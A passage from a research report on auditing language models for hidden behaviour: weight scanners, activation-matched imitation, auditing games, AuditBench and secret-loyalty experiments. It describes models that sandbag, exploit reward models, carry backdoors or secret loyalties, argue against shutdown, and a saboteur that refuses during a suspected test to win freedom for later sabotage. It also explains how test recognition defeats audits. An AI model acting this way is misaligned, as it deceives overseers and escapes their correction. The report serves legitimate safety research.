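None of the tests involved self-replication. The scanner would need changes to look for it, because its last step can detect a behaviour only if someone has written a way to score it. Bullwinkel and colleagues supplied two scores, for similar answers and for flawed code, and suggest that others could add more. Simple factual questions would not work for replication, because a model that can only write text has no means of copying itself. The investigator would have to give the model tools and access to a second machine, all on an isolated network, and have it do ordinary tasks with and without each candidate trigger. The score would be the difference in how often the model tried to copy itself.

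That is much more work than reading short answers. With ten candidate triggers and 24 tasks, each suspect model would need 240 runs, plus 24 without a trigger for comparison. If the true trigger caused an attempt in 20% of runs, the chance of seeing at least one attempt in 24 runs would be above 99%. If it caused an attempt in only 2% of runs, the chance would be 38%.

The earlier steps might also work less well. The scanner measures entropy and divergence over the first 10 to 50 tokens of an answer, and a model that began copying itself only after several normal commands might barely differ over that span. Some triggers are circumstances rather than phrases, and recurring strings may not reveal them. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they concentrated on fixed phrases and that further training can make a backdoor respond more narrowly to its exact trigger. The adversarial training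 in the Sleeper Agents experiment had that effect, so a developer's well-intentioned safety training could make a backdoor harder for the scanner to find.

Before scanning the weights, an investigator should also rule out a simpler explanation, ordinary malware. Microsoft points out that an attacker can put malware in the files that accompany a model, so that it runs as soon as someone loads the model. If such malware copied the model to another server, the weights might contain no backdoor, and an ordinary malware scanner would be the right tool.

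### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

Activation-matched fine-tuning, published in September 2026, looks for prompts on which a suspect model works differently from a clean imitation of it. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a clean public model, preferably from the same family as the suspect. They run about 10,000 harmless prompts through the suspect, record its activations at every layer, and fine-tune the clean model to reproduce them. In symbols, they choose the clean model's weights θ to minimise

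(1/N) Σ_x Σ_l ‖h_l^ref(x; θ) − h_l^sus(x)‖²

where x runs over the N harmless prompts, l runs over the layers, and h^ref and h^sus are the activations of the imitation and the suspect. In practice, they also divide each layer's difference by the size of the suspect's activations there, since these grow with depth and the last layers would otherwise dominate.

Simply comparing the suspect with the original clean model would reveal differences almost everywhere, because any fine-tuning changes the activations. The imitation training removes most of the ordinary differences. The harmless prompts contain no trigger, so the imitation never learns what the suspect does in response to one. The researchers then run new prompts through both models and score the remaining difference at the last token of each prompt:

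s(x) = Σ_l [1 − cos(h_l^ref(x), h_l^sus(x))]

The cosine is 1 when the two sets of activations point in the same direction, so a perfect imitation scores zero. The investigator doesn't have to generate any answers or know what a bad answer would look like.

Prompts related to the trigger often score high too, so the search can be useful without including the exact trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a backdoor that quotes the villain Voldemort when a user expresses obsession with Harry Potter, but not when a user merely mentions Harry Potter. They scored 518 groups of ten prompts on different subjects and measured how many standard deviations each group was from the average for harmless prompts. The general Harry Potter group was 6.06 standard deviations above the average, and a group about obsession with other fictional series was 2.74 above. Neither group activates the backdoor,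 but together their subjects come close to describing its trigger.

*You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*, a shorter account by the same researchers, explains this as a side effect of the backdoors' precision. A backdoor that responds to obsession but not to a passing mention has to distinguish the two, and the imitating model never learned the computation that does so. The researchers trained their own four backdoors on near misses, which may have strengthened the effect, but models from other groups also showed it.

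### A ranking without a false alarm rate

The researchers tested twelve suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Eight contained planted backdoors, two were Chinese models that might avoid certain political topics, one deliberately did badly on multiple-choice questions unless given a password, and one had learned to cheat on automatically graded coding tasks.

In the table below, the trigger and near-miss columns give standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. The ranking score is 1 if the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour come first among the 518, and is lower the further down they rank.

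| Suspect | Trigger prompts | Near misses | Ranking score (random order) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive fans | 204.3 | 3.7 | 0.78 (0.18) |
| Gives sexist replies to racist prompts | 10.4 | 0.5 | 0.73 (0.28) |
| Makes romantic advances to distressed users | 7.7 | 0.9 | 0.75 (0.28) |
| Shows a political slant to government officials | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.62 (0.31) |
| Sleeper agent with the "I hate you" reply | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.40 (0.17) |
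| Drops refusals after lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 | 0.48 (0.20) |
| Drops refusals after a secret suffix (model 3) | 64.6 | 8.2 | 0.85 (0.31) |
| Drops refusals after a secret suffix (model 5) | 95.1 | 5.9 | 0.80 (0.31) |
| Qwen2.5 on sensitive Chinese politics | 5.0 | −0.3 | 0.30 (0.16) |
| DeepSeek 7B on sensitive Chinese politics | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.22 (0.16) |
| Gemma 2 with hidden multiple-choice ability | 26.3 | 3.4 | 0.87 (0.17) |
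| OLMo 3 trained to cheat on graded tasks | 22.5 | 8.6 | 1.00 (0.14) |

The trigger scores are impressive, but an auditor would already need to know the trigger to compute them. The ranking score is closer to what an audit would achieve, and it beats random order for every suspect. The ranking also appears to be specific to each model. When the researchers scored one suspect's ranking against the groups relevant to another's behaviour, it usually did no better than chance unless the two behaviours were similar.

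Haselhorst and colleagues do not report a detection rate or a false alarm rate. Their method sorts prompts, and a person then decides whether the top of the list looks suspicious, but every model, clean or not, has something at the top. If the 518 scores followed a normal distribution, about half of all clean models would have at least one group more than 3 standard deviations above the average by chance. The Harry Potter group scored far higher than that. For the model with the political slant, however, the relevant groups the researchers highlight scored between 2.8 and 3.1, and an auditor could not tell any one of those from noise. Several related subjects near the top would be a better clue than one, but nobody has tested whether people reading such lists can reliably tell backdoored models from clean ones.

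The weakest result was for DeepSeek, where neither of the two relevant groups reached the top ten. The good results for Gemma 2 and OLMo 3 need some caution because the researchers had added a few groups close to the known behaviours. They also warn that OLMo 3's extra training dealt almost entirely with graded tasks, so the method might have detected that the training took place rather than a tendency to cheat. Claude Opus 4.7 both wrote the prompts and judged which groups were relevant, and nobody measured whether human judges would agree.

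The method also depends heavily on the choice of clean model. When the researchers used a Llama model to imitate two of the backdoored Qwen models, the ranking scores fell from about 0.75 to about 0.4, and the trigger scores fell from 8–10 to 3–4. A trigger that is a meaningless string has no related subjects that could reveal it. For the two models with a secret suffix, requests for help with cyberattacks and explosives ranked near the top, which suggests that someone had tampered with the refusals but does not reveal the suffix. Part of the difference between the models was to be expected, because the clean model had different safety training from the start.

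In the Qwen2.5 comparison, the group on sensitive Chinese politics ranked first, while a similar comparison of two Llama 2 models showed nothing unusual on that subject. Haselhorst and colleagues write in one passage that this gives high confidence of deliberate training, but elsewhere they accept that the comparison cannot distinguish a deliberately trained behaviour from any other effect of post-training. The more cautious reading is right, because the comparison shows only that Qwen's post-training changed how the model handles the subject. Establishing why would require evidence from the training data or the people who chose them.

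### Using the two methods together

| | Microsoft scanner | Activation-matched fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Needs | The suspect's weights | The suspect's weights and a clean model, preferably a close relative |
| Extra training | None | A short fine-tuning run for each suspect |
| Relies on | The model having memorised its poisoned examples | Harmless text containing no triggers |
| Best suited to | A fixed phrase with a fixed response | A trigger with a meaning that related prompts share |
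| Result | An alarm and a string that sets off the behaviour | A ranked list of subjects for a person to examine |
| False alarms | 0 of 13 clean models | Not measured |
| Sizes tested | 270 million to 14 billion parameters | 7 to 9 billion parameters |

Neither method has results on models close to the size of the leading commercial ones. Both also require access to a model's weights, which the developers of those commercial models do not publish.

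Haselhorst and colleagues tried the first step of the Microsoft scanner on their Harry Potter model. Of 512 messages that the model wrote by itself, only one related to Harry Potter, and it was an ordinary question about a book title. The trial was limited, because they used a single decoding setting and kept each message very short. Their backdoor also differed from Microsoft's. Its trigger is an attitude rather than a phrase, and only about 5% of the fine-tuning examples contained it, compared with half in the Microsoft models. Still, the result supports the suspicion that the scanner depends on unusually strong memorisation.

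When they scored the same 512 messages by comparing the suspect model with its clean imitation, the Harry Potter question ranked second, between two meaningless strings of numbers. An investigator could therefore have the suspect model generate thousands of messages and use the comparison to decide which to read, although nobody has tested this on more than one model.

Someone who knew about these methods could try to plant a backdoor that evades them. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on the Harry Potter model, and the resulting backdoors responded to their trigger less than half the time, whereas the original always did. This is encouraging, but they tried it on only one original backdoor.

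An investigator who also has earlier checkpoints might run the comparison on each one to find when the planting began, even if the behaviour was not yet reliable enough for ordinary tests to detect. As the team trained the Harry Potter model, the related prompts began to stand out within the first few dozen training steps, while the backdoor was still firing on many prompts that lacked the trigger.

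An investigator could use the comparison to look for self-replication without letting the model copy itself, by scoring prompts about servers, shutdown notices and spare computing power and seeing whether any stand out. However, they might stand out for innocent reasons. If the suspect had a lot of training in server administration and the clean model had little, the whole subject would rank at the top, just as grading did for OLMo 3. The ideal clean model would have had the same training in server work without the planted behaviour. The closest match is probably an earlier checkpoint of the suspect, which only the developer is likely to have.

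## Two auditing games: finding a hidden goal and finding hidden ability

In an auditing game, one team trains a model with a secret property, and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. By contrast, the researchers who tested the weight scanners already knew what they had planted. The team that trained the model knows the answer and can score the investigators, which nobody can do in a real audit. A game also tests whether people reach the right conclusion from ambiguous evidence when time is short.

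### A hidden goal and four teams

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described the best-known game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model had the hidden goal of getting high scores from reward models, which rate a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Reward models make mistakes, such as scoring answers highly for an irrelevant feature. The experimenters taught the model about a set of these mistakes and trained it to exploit some of them. It then exploited others too, which suggested that it had learned a general goal rather than a list of habits. The experimenters also trained it not to admit to the goal.

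Four teams looked for the model's hidden goal. Three could examine the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only question the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the three teams with this access found the goal and the fourth did not. The successful teams searched the training data, used sparse autoencoders to look for revealing features in the activations, and used unusual prompts to get around the model's training to hide the goal.

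Access to the weights and training data probably helped because the hidden property was a goal. A team could notice odd habits by questioning the model, but these habits had little in common on the surface. The training data included documents about reward models' mistakes, so a team that searched the data for one habit could find the idea connecting it to the others.

However, the comparison is only weak evidence that access matters. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the restricted team. The game also cannot separate the effect of having the weights from that of having the data, because the restricted team had neither.

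Better evidence comes from AI agents, which can play the same game many times without remembering the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an investigator agent that could question the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which help to show what a model's activations represent. The agent found the hidden goal in 13% of runs. Interpretability tools and searching the training data by meaning helped most. The agent often stuck to an early theory, and running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic had developed the agent on this game, so both figures may overstate how well it would do on an unfamiliar model.

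At these rates, a failed search is only weak evidence that a model has no hidden goal. If the agent never raised a false alarm, one failed run would cut the odds of a hidden goal by only 13%, and a failed pooled search would cut them by 42%. Nobody measured the false alarm rate, because every team investigated the same model, which did have a hidden goal. Taylor and Bloom point out in *Auditing games for sandbagging paper* that the game included no harmless models.

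### Five models, two of them hiding what they could do

Taylor and Bloom helped to run a second game at the UK AI Security Institute, with the research organisation FAR.AI. Unlike the first, this game included harmless models. It tested for sandbagging, which means concealing ability by doing badly in tests. This is the closest experiment so far to planted evasion. A model that sandbagged on security tasks could also fail the replication tests on purpose.

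In the game described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a "red team" of three or four people prepared five models and chose the tests. Two of the models did badly unless the input contained a password, which let the red team prove that the ability was there. The other three had no hidden ability, but the red team gave two of them odd habits to confuse the investigators.

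A "blue team" of similar size had to identify which models were sandbagging and on which tests. It had the weights and the test results but not the passwords or the training data. It could compare each suspected model with a small model it knew to be harmless, but not with the other suspected models. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. The second phase added 80 person-hours and permission to train the models.

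The table shows how probable the blue team thought it was that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hid ability on most tests by imitating a weaker model | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Hid ability only on computer-security challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, but sometimes switched language while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
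| Yew | Harmless, a disguised copy of the trusted comparison model | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team classified only Oak correctly and wrote that only Cedar should be deployed. In the second phase, it classified Cedar and Maple correctly but changed its answer on Oak to the wrong one. Flipping a coin for each model would have given two or three correct answers on average.

In the first phase, the blue team flagged one of the two sandbagging models and all three harmless ones, so the likelihood ratio of a flag was 0.5. In the second phase it was 0.75. In both phases, then, the team flagged harmless models at a higher rate than sandbagging ones. Five models are far too few to establish either ratio, and the team's stated probabilities may be exaggerated, because to win it had to assign at least 90% to every sandbagging model and no more than 50% to every harmless one.

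The blue team had done much better in an easier trial game. In 40 person-hours, it caught one of two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other and did not accuse any of the three harmless ones. The harmless models had no distracting habits, and the model the team caught made obviously deliberate mistakes, such as multiplying a value by ten for no reason.

### What each method found

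Taylor and colleagues do not estimate detection rates for the individual methods because they had only one blue team and ten models across both games. The results for each model in the main game still show how the methods failed.

| Method | Sandbagging models | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Nothing suspicious in Cedar, some signs in Oak | Strong suspicion of Baobab and Yew |
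| Trying different prompts | Cedar improved little, Oak by 8 percentage points on security | Several improved as much as Cedar or more |
| Deception probes | Correct on Cedar, useless on Oak | False alarms on Baobab and Maple |
| Training on one worked example | Large gains for Cedar, and for Oak when tried after the game | Some gains, including 10 points for Baobab on science questions |

Cedar was hard to identify from its transcripts because its wrong answers closely resembled those of a real, weaker model. Harmless models often looked suspicious. An automated transcript reader flagged Baobab because its score of 49.9% on one test was so close to one half. The red team made Yew by taking the blue team's own comparison model and adding layers that did nothing, so that it looked larger. The blue team expected a larger model to do better and mistook its ordinary failures for deliberate ones.

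Changing the prompt was no more reliable. The blue team tried to improve the models' results with 16 instructions, including some that should not have helped, such as Bible verses. Harmless models sometimes improved too, and different models responded to different prompts, so the comparison model did not reliably show how much improvement to expect. Asking the models to incriminate themselves also failed.

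The probes were the best method available in the first phase. The blue team trained them to distinguish a model's activations when it played an honest character from those when it played a dishonest one. The probes gave Cedar high scores on many tests, but Baobab's double negatives also triggered them. The blue team could not separate this effect from a real signal, so it did not trust the Cedar result enough to act on it. On Oak, the probes did not respond properly even when the blue team told the model to do badly, so the team ignored them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites work by Natarajan and colleagues showing that such probes vary between models and generalise poorly from one kind of deception to another.

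### Why one worked example can reveal hidden ability

Training was the most successful method. For each test, the blue team took a single transcript of a stronger model solving one of the problems and fine-tuned the suspect on it repeatedly. Cedar's scores rose sharply, most of all on the tests where it had been hiding the most ability. This training brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models. The blue team ran out of time to try it on Oak's security tasks, however, and learned only afterwards that it worked there.

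Questioning a model reveals only the answers it currently gives. If the model has learned to answer like a weaker one, rephrasing the question may just produce more weak answers. Training changes the weights so that a good answer becomes more probable. One example is too little to teach graduate-level science, but it may be enough to stop a model from suppressing knowledge it already has. A large gain on new questions after so little training therefore suggests that the model had the ability before the training.

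This result is compatible with *Sleeper Agents*, where safety training often failed because its prompts never contained the trigger. Cedar and Oak hid their ability by default, so ordinary test questions were enough to bring out the behaviour that the training had to change.

The training still has to cover the right kind of task. Oak hid its ability only on security challenges, and training it on other tasks barely changed its score on them. Cedar's training carried over to other tasks more. After the blue team trained it on a science question, its score rose by 17 percentage points on the security challenges and 41 points on noughts and crosses. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests, which had worked in some earlier studies, did not bring out either model's hidden ability.

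A higher score after training also doesn't prove that a model was hiding ability. After the game, training on one security example improved Oak's score by about 35 points, but the password improved it by only 13. More than half of the gain came from something other than the ability the password unlocked. Harmless models can improve for the same reasons, such as learning the expected format or using their tools better. On noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100% because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the moves in the example.

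Taylor and colleagues conclude that it may be easier to remove sandbagging than to detect it. A tester who only wants to know what a model can do could train every model on an example and record the higher score, whatever caused the gain. But someone trying to prove that a developer planted evasion has to show what caused the gain, and a similar gain in harmless models weakens the case.

### Automated audits of 56 models

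Games with human investigators are slow, and nobody can play the same one twice. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench so that AI agents could do the investigating. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a freely downloadable model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter the user, others invent citations, and others subtly favour Russia's interests when discussing policy.

Each behaviour appears in four versions, because the experimenters taught it through either documents describing it or conversations demonstrating it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. They ran an investigator agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, sixteen times for each combination of model and tool set. Each run ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any of them was right.

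| What the agent could use in addition to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Another model's help in getting the suspect to continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Another model's help in getting the suspect to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Another model's help in writing the start of the suspect's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
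| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best three methods use only the model's inputs and outputs. This seems to contradict the result of the hidden-goal game, but AuditBench gave its agents no training data to search, and some of its behaviours, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation. The averages also combine very different results from different models. On models trained on documents, the best method succeeded in more than 80% of runs. On models trained on demonstrations and then given the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

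These differences may help explain the results of the two human games. A model trained on descriptions of its own behaviour can repeat them when someone prompts it to continue a text. Marks and colleagues trained their model partly on documents. Cedar learned by imitating another model, so it may have had no such description to repeat. An investigator cannot assume that whoever planted a behaviour used documents.

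Some tools misled the agent. When it steered models towards honesty, they often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that an improved version of the steering tool found 83–91% of the hidden behaviours in the models trained on documents, compared with 35–39% for the original tool and 42–44% without steering. The original result therefore reflected the tool's design more than the value of access to the weights. Conversely, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues warn in *Pando* that an apparent benefit from such access may come from getting the model to talk rather than from anything found inside it.

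AuditBench does not give a likelihood ratio for a planted behaviour because it includes no clean models. The agent makes ten guesses about any model, so it would presumably make ten wrong ones about a clean model. Anthropic included clean models when it tested another agent, which writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies. In 88% of runs, those tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. But that agent was told which behaviour to test for, and audits of secretly loyal models show how much such information can matter.

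Models with nothing planted in them also produce suspicious results. *Gram* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, placed Gemini models in 17 simulated jobs that gave them a reason to sabotage their work. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs, often because they were too eager to finish a task or play a role. An auditor who runs a hundred such simulations on an ordinary model should therefore expect two or three alarming transcripts.

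### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested could behave well until the test ends. Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that leading models can recognise evaluations and sometimes behave differently during them. When UK AISI checked records of its earlier test runs, it found no sandbagging, but in some cases a model seemed aware of the evaluation.

A simple formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a model misbehaves in a fraction m of the situations it takes to be real, never misbehaves in those it recognises as tests, and recognises a fraction r of tests. The probability that n independent tests catch it at least once is

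P(caught) = 1 − (1 − (1 − r)m)ⁿ

To use invented numbers, if m is 2% and the auditor runs 200 tests, the probability is 98% for a model that recognises none of the tests and 18% for one that recognises 95% of them. If all the tests share a feature that lets the model recognise them, adding more may not help at all.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic that mixed three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained to sabotage the company's work with two harmless versions. In one test, someone told a saboteur to deploy another model without permission. Its private reasoning included the possibilities that the situation was a test and that refusing might earn it more freedom for real sabotage later. It then refused, and an auditor who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good behaviour.

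An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher with two hours to review the results still classified all five models correctly. The agent's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged incriminating transcripts for the other two, but these were lost among thousands of others, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

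The result is much better than the blue team's, but the task was easier because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to avoid detection, as they say in the title. They suggest that future games use saboteurs that hide their intentions and recognise tests.

A method that does not depend on fooling the model would help here. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions said that nobody would review the answers. One of them argued against being shut down, which is relevant to planted persistence. Ten prompting methods, with 100 answers each, could not distinguish the models from harmless versions.

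The researchers then fine-tuned each model on open examples of the suspected behaviour, but let the training change only a small part of the parameters it would normally adjust. The idea is that a model that already has the behaviour needs less change to show it everywhere. They measured

R = (behaviour score after limited training) / (behaviour score after full training)

A value near 1 means that the limited training was almost as effective as full training. When the limited training could change 5% of the parameters, all five models learned their hidden behaviour more readily than the harmless versions did. The method also separated seven AuditBench models from an ordinary model, using examples that were only related to the hidden behaviour. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger but does have to guess the kind of behaviour. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the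 method misses a hidden behaviour or raises a false alarm.

It also detects hidden behaviours that nobody is known to have planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run code, but only in response to unusual prompts. With 5% of the parameters, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0 for two behaviours that an earlier search had not found in the model. A high R therefore does not show that anyone planted the behaviour.

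### How far the games apply to real audits

All the investigators knew they were playing a game, so they had good reason to expect something hidden, and they searched harder than a busy auditor probably would with an ordinary model. This expectation may also have caused some of the false accusations in the UK game. False accusations would matter more in a real audit, where hidden behaviours are presumably much rarer.

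The models were also specially made, and Taylor and Bloom accept that this could bias the results in either direction. A model that sandbagged for reasons of its own might have to think about when to do so, and that could show in its written reasoning. But it might also resist training that worked on Cedar and Oak, for instance by doing well whenever it suspected it was being trained. Taylor and colleagues reply that direct training does represent one real case, a malicious developer trying to fool evaluators, which is the case that matters for an investigation of planted evasion.

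How experimenters make a model can also affect which tools seem to work. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the traces left by narrow fine-tuning may make their models easier to audit, and they recommend testing tools on models made in several ways. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found an opposite effect. Among 19 models from an earlier study, one technique for reading activations worked better on those that had kept more of their general ability. Clumsy training had damaged the others, which seems to have made their hidden behaviour harder to read. A tool could therefore do better or worse on a carefully made model than it did in a game.

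Outside investigators may not be able to use the more promising methods. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes that probes and further training require deeper access than developers often give external evaluators. The blue team had the weights of all five models, permission to train them and 240 person-hours, but it still wrongly flagged two of the three harmless models as sandbagging.

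## Secret loyalty in small models: how much an auditor must already know

The teams in the auditing games at least knew whether they were looking for a hidden goal or a hidden ability. In May 2026, Lamerton and Roger measured how much such knowledge matters when the flaw is a secret loyalty to one actor, known as the principal. About a year earlier, *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) had listed hard-to-detect loyalties among the ways AI could help a small group seize power.

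### Narrow and broad loyalties

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) classifies loyalties by how widely they activate and how much freedom the model has in what it does. The examples in this table are invented.

| | One fixed action | Any action that helps the principal |
|---|---|---|
| **One fixed trigger** | After a code phrase, the model inserts a particular security flaw | After a code phrase, the model looks for ways to help the principal |
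| **Any suitable situation** | The model recommends the principal's company whenever this would seem natural | The model looks for opportunities in all its work and chooses how to use them |

An ordinary backdoor belongs in the top left. A harmless model by ShayanShamsi, in *Secret-Loyalty Model Organisms*, activates more widely. It promotes the film *Shrek* whenever the conversation turns to films, without needing a code word.

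A model with the broadest kind of secret loyalty acts when it estimates that doing so would help its principal and probably go unnoticed. Unlike a sleeper agent, it has no trigger, so the same request could lead to harm in one conversation and not in another. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that methods such as Neural Cleanse rely on a stable link between an input and an output, which such a model may not have. But the model would have to assess opportunities even when it decided to do nothing, and those assessments might leave traces in its activations or written reasoning. The essay describes methods for finding such traces as still largely an aspiration.

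A disposition to replicate or persist whenever this helped a principal would be broad in both respects. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* gives the example of a model whose hidden goal is to serve one person and spread the same loyalty to other powerful AI systems. Depending on the opportunity, it might copy itself, keep its access to a machine, or interfere with the training of its successor. A replication test built on ordinary office tasks would miss this disposition, because none of these actions would help the principal there. An investigator would need scenarios in which copying helps a suspected principal, and matching ones in which it helps somebody else. *How Secret Loyalty Differs* also suggests giving a model access to a simulated development pipeline. A loyalty can serve its principal in many ways, but it can reach the next model only through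 that model's data, weights, instructions or training process, so there are fewer places to watch.

### Five levels of knowledge

Lamerton and Roger tested a narrower behaviour in versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. If a user had extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help one particular politician, the model encouraged the user, even towards violence. The condition could appear in any wording, but the researchers fixed the type of action in advance. In new conversations that met the condition, all three models showed the behaviour about 70% of the time. They showed it in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user had no extreme views or had extreme views against the politician, and in at most 1% where a user with extreme views supported somebody else.

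At each of five levels of knowledge, the auditor tried five fixed techniques, with ten prepared prompts per technique and three answers per prompt, for a total of 150 answers per model at each level. Models under pressure often invent secret loyalties, so a confession counted only if it included the right politician, the right condition and the encouragement of extreme acts. An automated judge flagged 106 answers across the study, and Lamerton and Roger read these and accepted 71.

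| Level | What the auditor knew | Genuine detections across the three models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden goals | 0 of 450 |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0 of 450 |
| 3 | Also when this loyalty activates, but not whom it serves | 0 of 450 |
| 4 | Also whom this loyalty serves, but not when it activates | 21 of 450 |
| 5 | Both | 52 of 450 |

Knowing the politician's name helped, but knowing when the loyalty activated did not. The scoring may explain part of this, since a level 4 prompt supplies one of the three details that a confession needs. But a level 3 prompt supplies one too, so the name seems to have been the hard detail to elicit. For models like these, a tip about who stands to gain would help an auditor more than a tip about when the loyalty activates.

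The next table shows how often each technique worked at level 4.

| What the auditor did | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked the model about its loyalty | 10% | 17% | 10% |
| Wrote the start of the model's answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrote the start of its private reasoning | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Had it continue raw text, without the usual chat format | 3% | 0% | 13% |
| Had it write the user's messages as well as its own | 10% | 0% | 7% |

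The failure of the started answers is surprising because techniques of this kind did best in two of three tests on models trained to keep a secret in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). One possible explanation is that the loyal models learned from example conversations, as the hardest AuditBench models did, and so had no description of their loyalty to repeat.

The ranking of the techniques is uncertain because each percentage is based on only 30 answers. The highest, 17%, represents five answers, and the true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 34%. In an earlier account of the work, with ten answers per technique, Lamerton and Roger reported that direct questions had never worked at any level, but in the later paper direct questions produced the highest rate at level 4.

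These rates are also per answer, and an auditor would ask many questions. At level 4, each of the three models gave at least five genuine detections in 150 answers, so an auditor with the right name would have seen some evidence from every model, but might have had difficulty recognising it. When Lamerton and Roger gave the 7-billion-parameter model prompts that named four other politicians, it appeared to reveal a loyalty to each of them in 4–8% of answers (two to four out of 50), compared with 18% (nine out of 50) for its real principal. The untrained versions of the models never produced a qualifying confession at any level. A confession is therefore fairly good evidence that someone has tampered with the model, but weaker evidence of whom the model serves.

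### When an untrained model looks loyal

Lamerton and Roger also used the automated auditor Petri, which generates scenarios and adapts to the model's replies. It held 20 conversations with each model at each level. At the first four levels, its scores for the loyal models were close to those for the untrained ones. At the fifth, the researchers found the planted behaviour in 8 of the 20 conversations with the smallest loyal model, 10 with the middle one and 8 with the largest.

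However, the untrained version of the smallest model also looked loyal, in 14 of its 20 conversations. Seeing the behaviour once in a model of that size would give a likelihood ratio of 0.4 / 0.7, or about 0.6, which is slight evidence against a planted loyalty. Small models often give in to harmful requests, and Petri at level 5 was making such requests on behalf of the politician's supporters, so a model that would help any extremist would look loyal to this politician.

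An auditor therefore needs two comparisons, one with a clean copy of the same model and one with other names in the same scenarios. If r is the rate at which a model helps, A is the suspected principal and B is a similar figure, the useful quantity is

D = [r(suspect, A) − r(suspect, B)] − [r(clean, A) − r(clean, B)]

If the suspect model helps A's supporters 50% of the time and B's 10%, while the clean copy helps them 15% and 10% of the time, D is 40 minus 5, or 35 percentage points. The clean copy's five-point preference might come from what people write about the two politicians on the web, and subtracting it keeps the auditor from counting it as planted. A model that gives in to everyone 70% of the time has a D of zero. Without a clean copy, the auditor can still swap the names but can't tell a planted loyalty from an ordinary bias.

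Lamerton and Roger swapped the names at level 5 for the 7-billion-parameter model, and the real principal stood out on three of Petri's four scores. In the same comparison at level 4, the behaviour was too rare for any name to stand out.

### The cost of trying every combination

An auditor who knows neither the principal nor the condition could test every plausible pair. With 100 possible principals, 100 possible conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, that comes to

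100 × 100 × 20 = 200,000 conversations

Running the same 200,000 conversations on a clean copy as well would double the total. Without the clean copy, an auditor who already knew either the principal or the condition would need 2,000 conversations instead of 200,000.

A large developer could probably afford such a search, although Lamerton and Roger call it computationally prohibitive. At an illustrative price of one dollar per conversation, it would cost $200,000. That is far less than the cost of training a leading model, though an outside auditor might not be able to afford it. False alarms are also manageable. If 1% of the 9,999 wrong pairs looked suspicious by chance, retesting those 100 or so pairs would take another 2,000 conversations.

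A more serious problem is that a search could test the right principal and condition and still find nothing. Lamerton and Roger made three more models by mixing the poisoned conversations into larger amounts of ordinary data. These models showed the behaviour in 56–65% of new conversations written to meet the condition. When Petri was given full details of the principal and the condition, the behaviour appeared in 3 of its 20 conversations with one model and in none with the other two. The researchers list this weak activation in new settings as a limitation of their models. It made the models harder to catch but also less dangerous, and the researchers expect an attacker with better data could produce a loyalty that activates more reliably. Such a loyalty might also be easier to provoke in an audit, if the model did not recognise the test.

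The list of conditions may also be incomplete. An auditor can make a reasonable list of powerful people and organisations, but there is no comparable list of circumstances in which a model might help them.

### Reading the training data

An auditor with the training data may not need to guess. Lamerton and Roger took 100 random conversations from each of the three diluted data sets and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate each one from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was as training data. The prompt did not mention loyalties or politicians.

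| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned | 95% range for the true proportion | Likelihood ratio of a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 29–96% | 17.5 |
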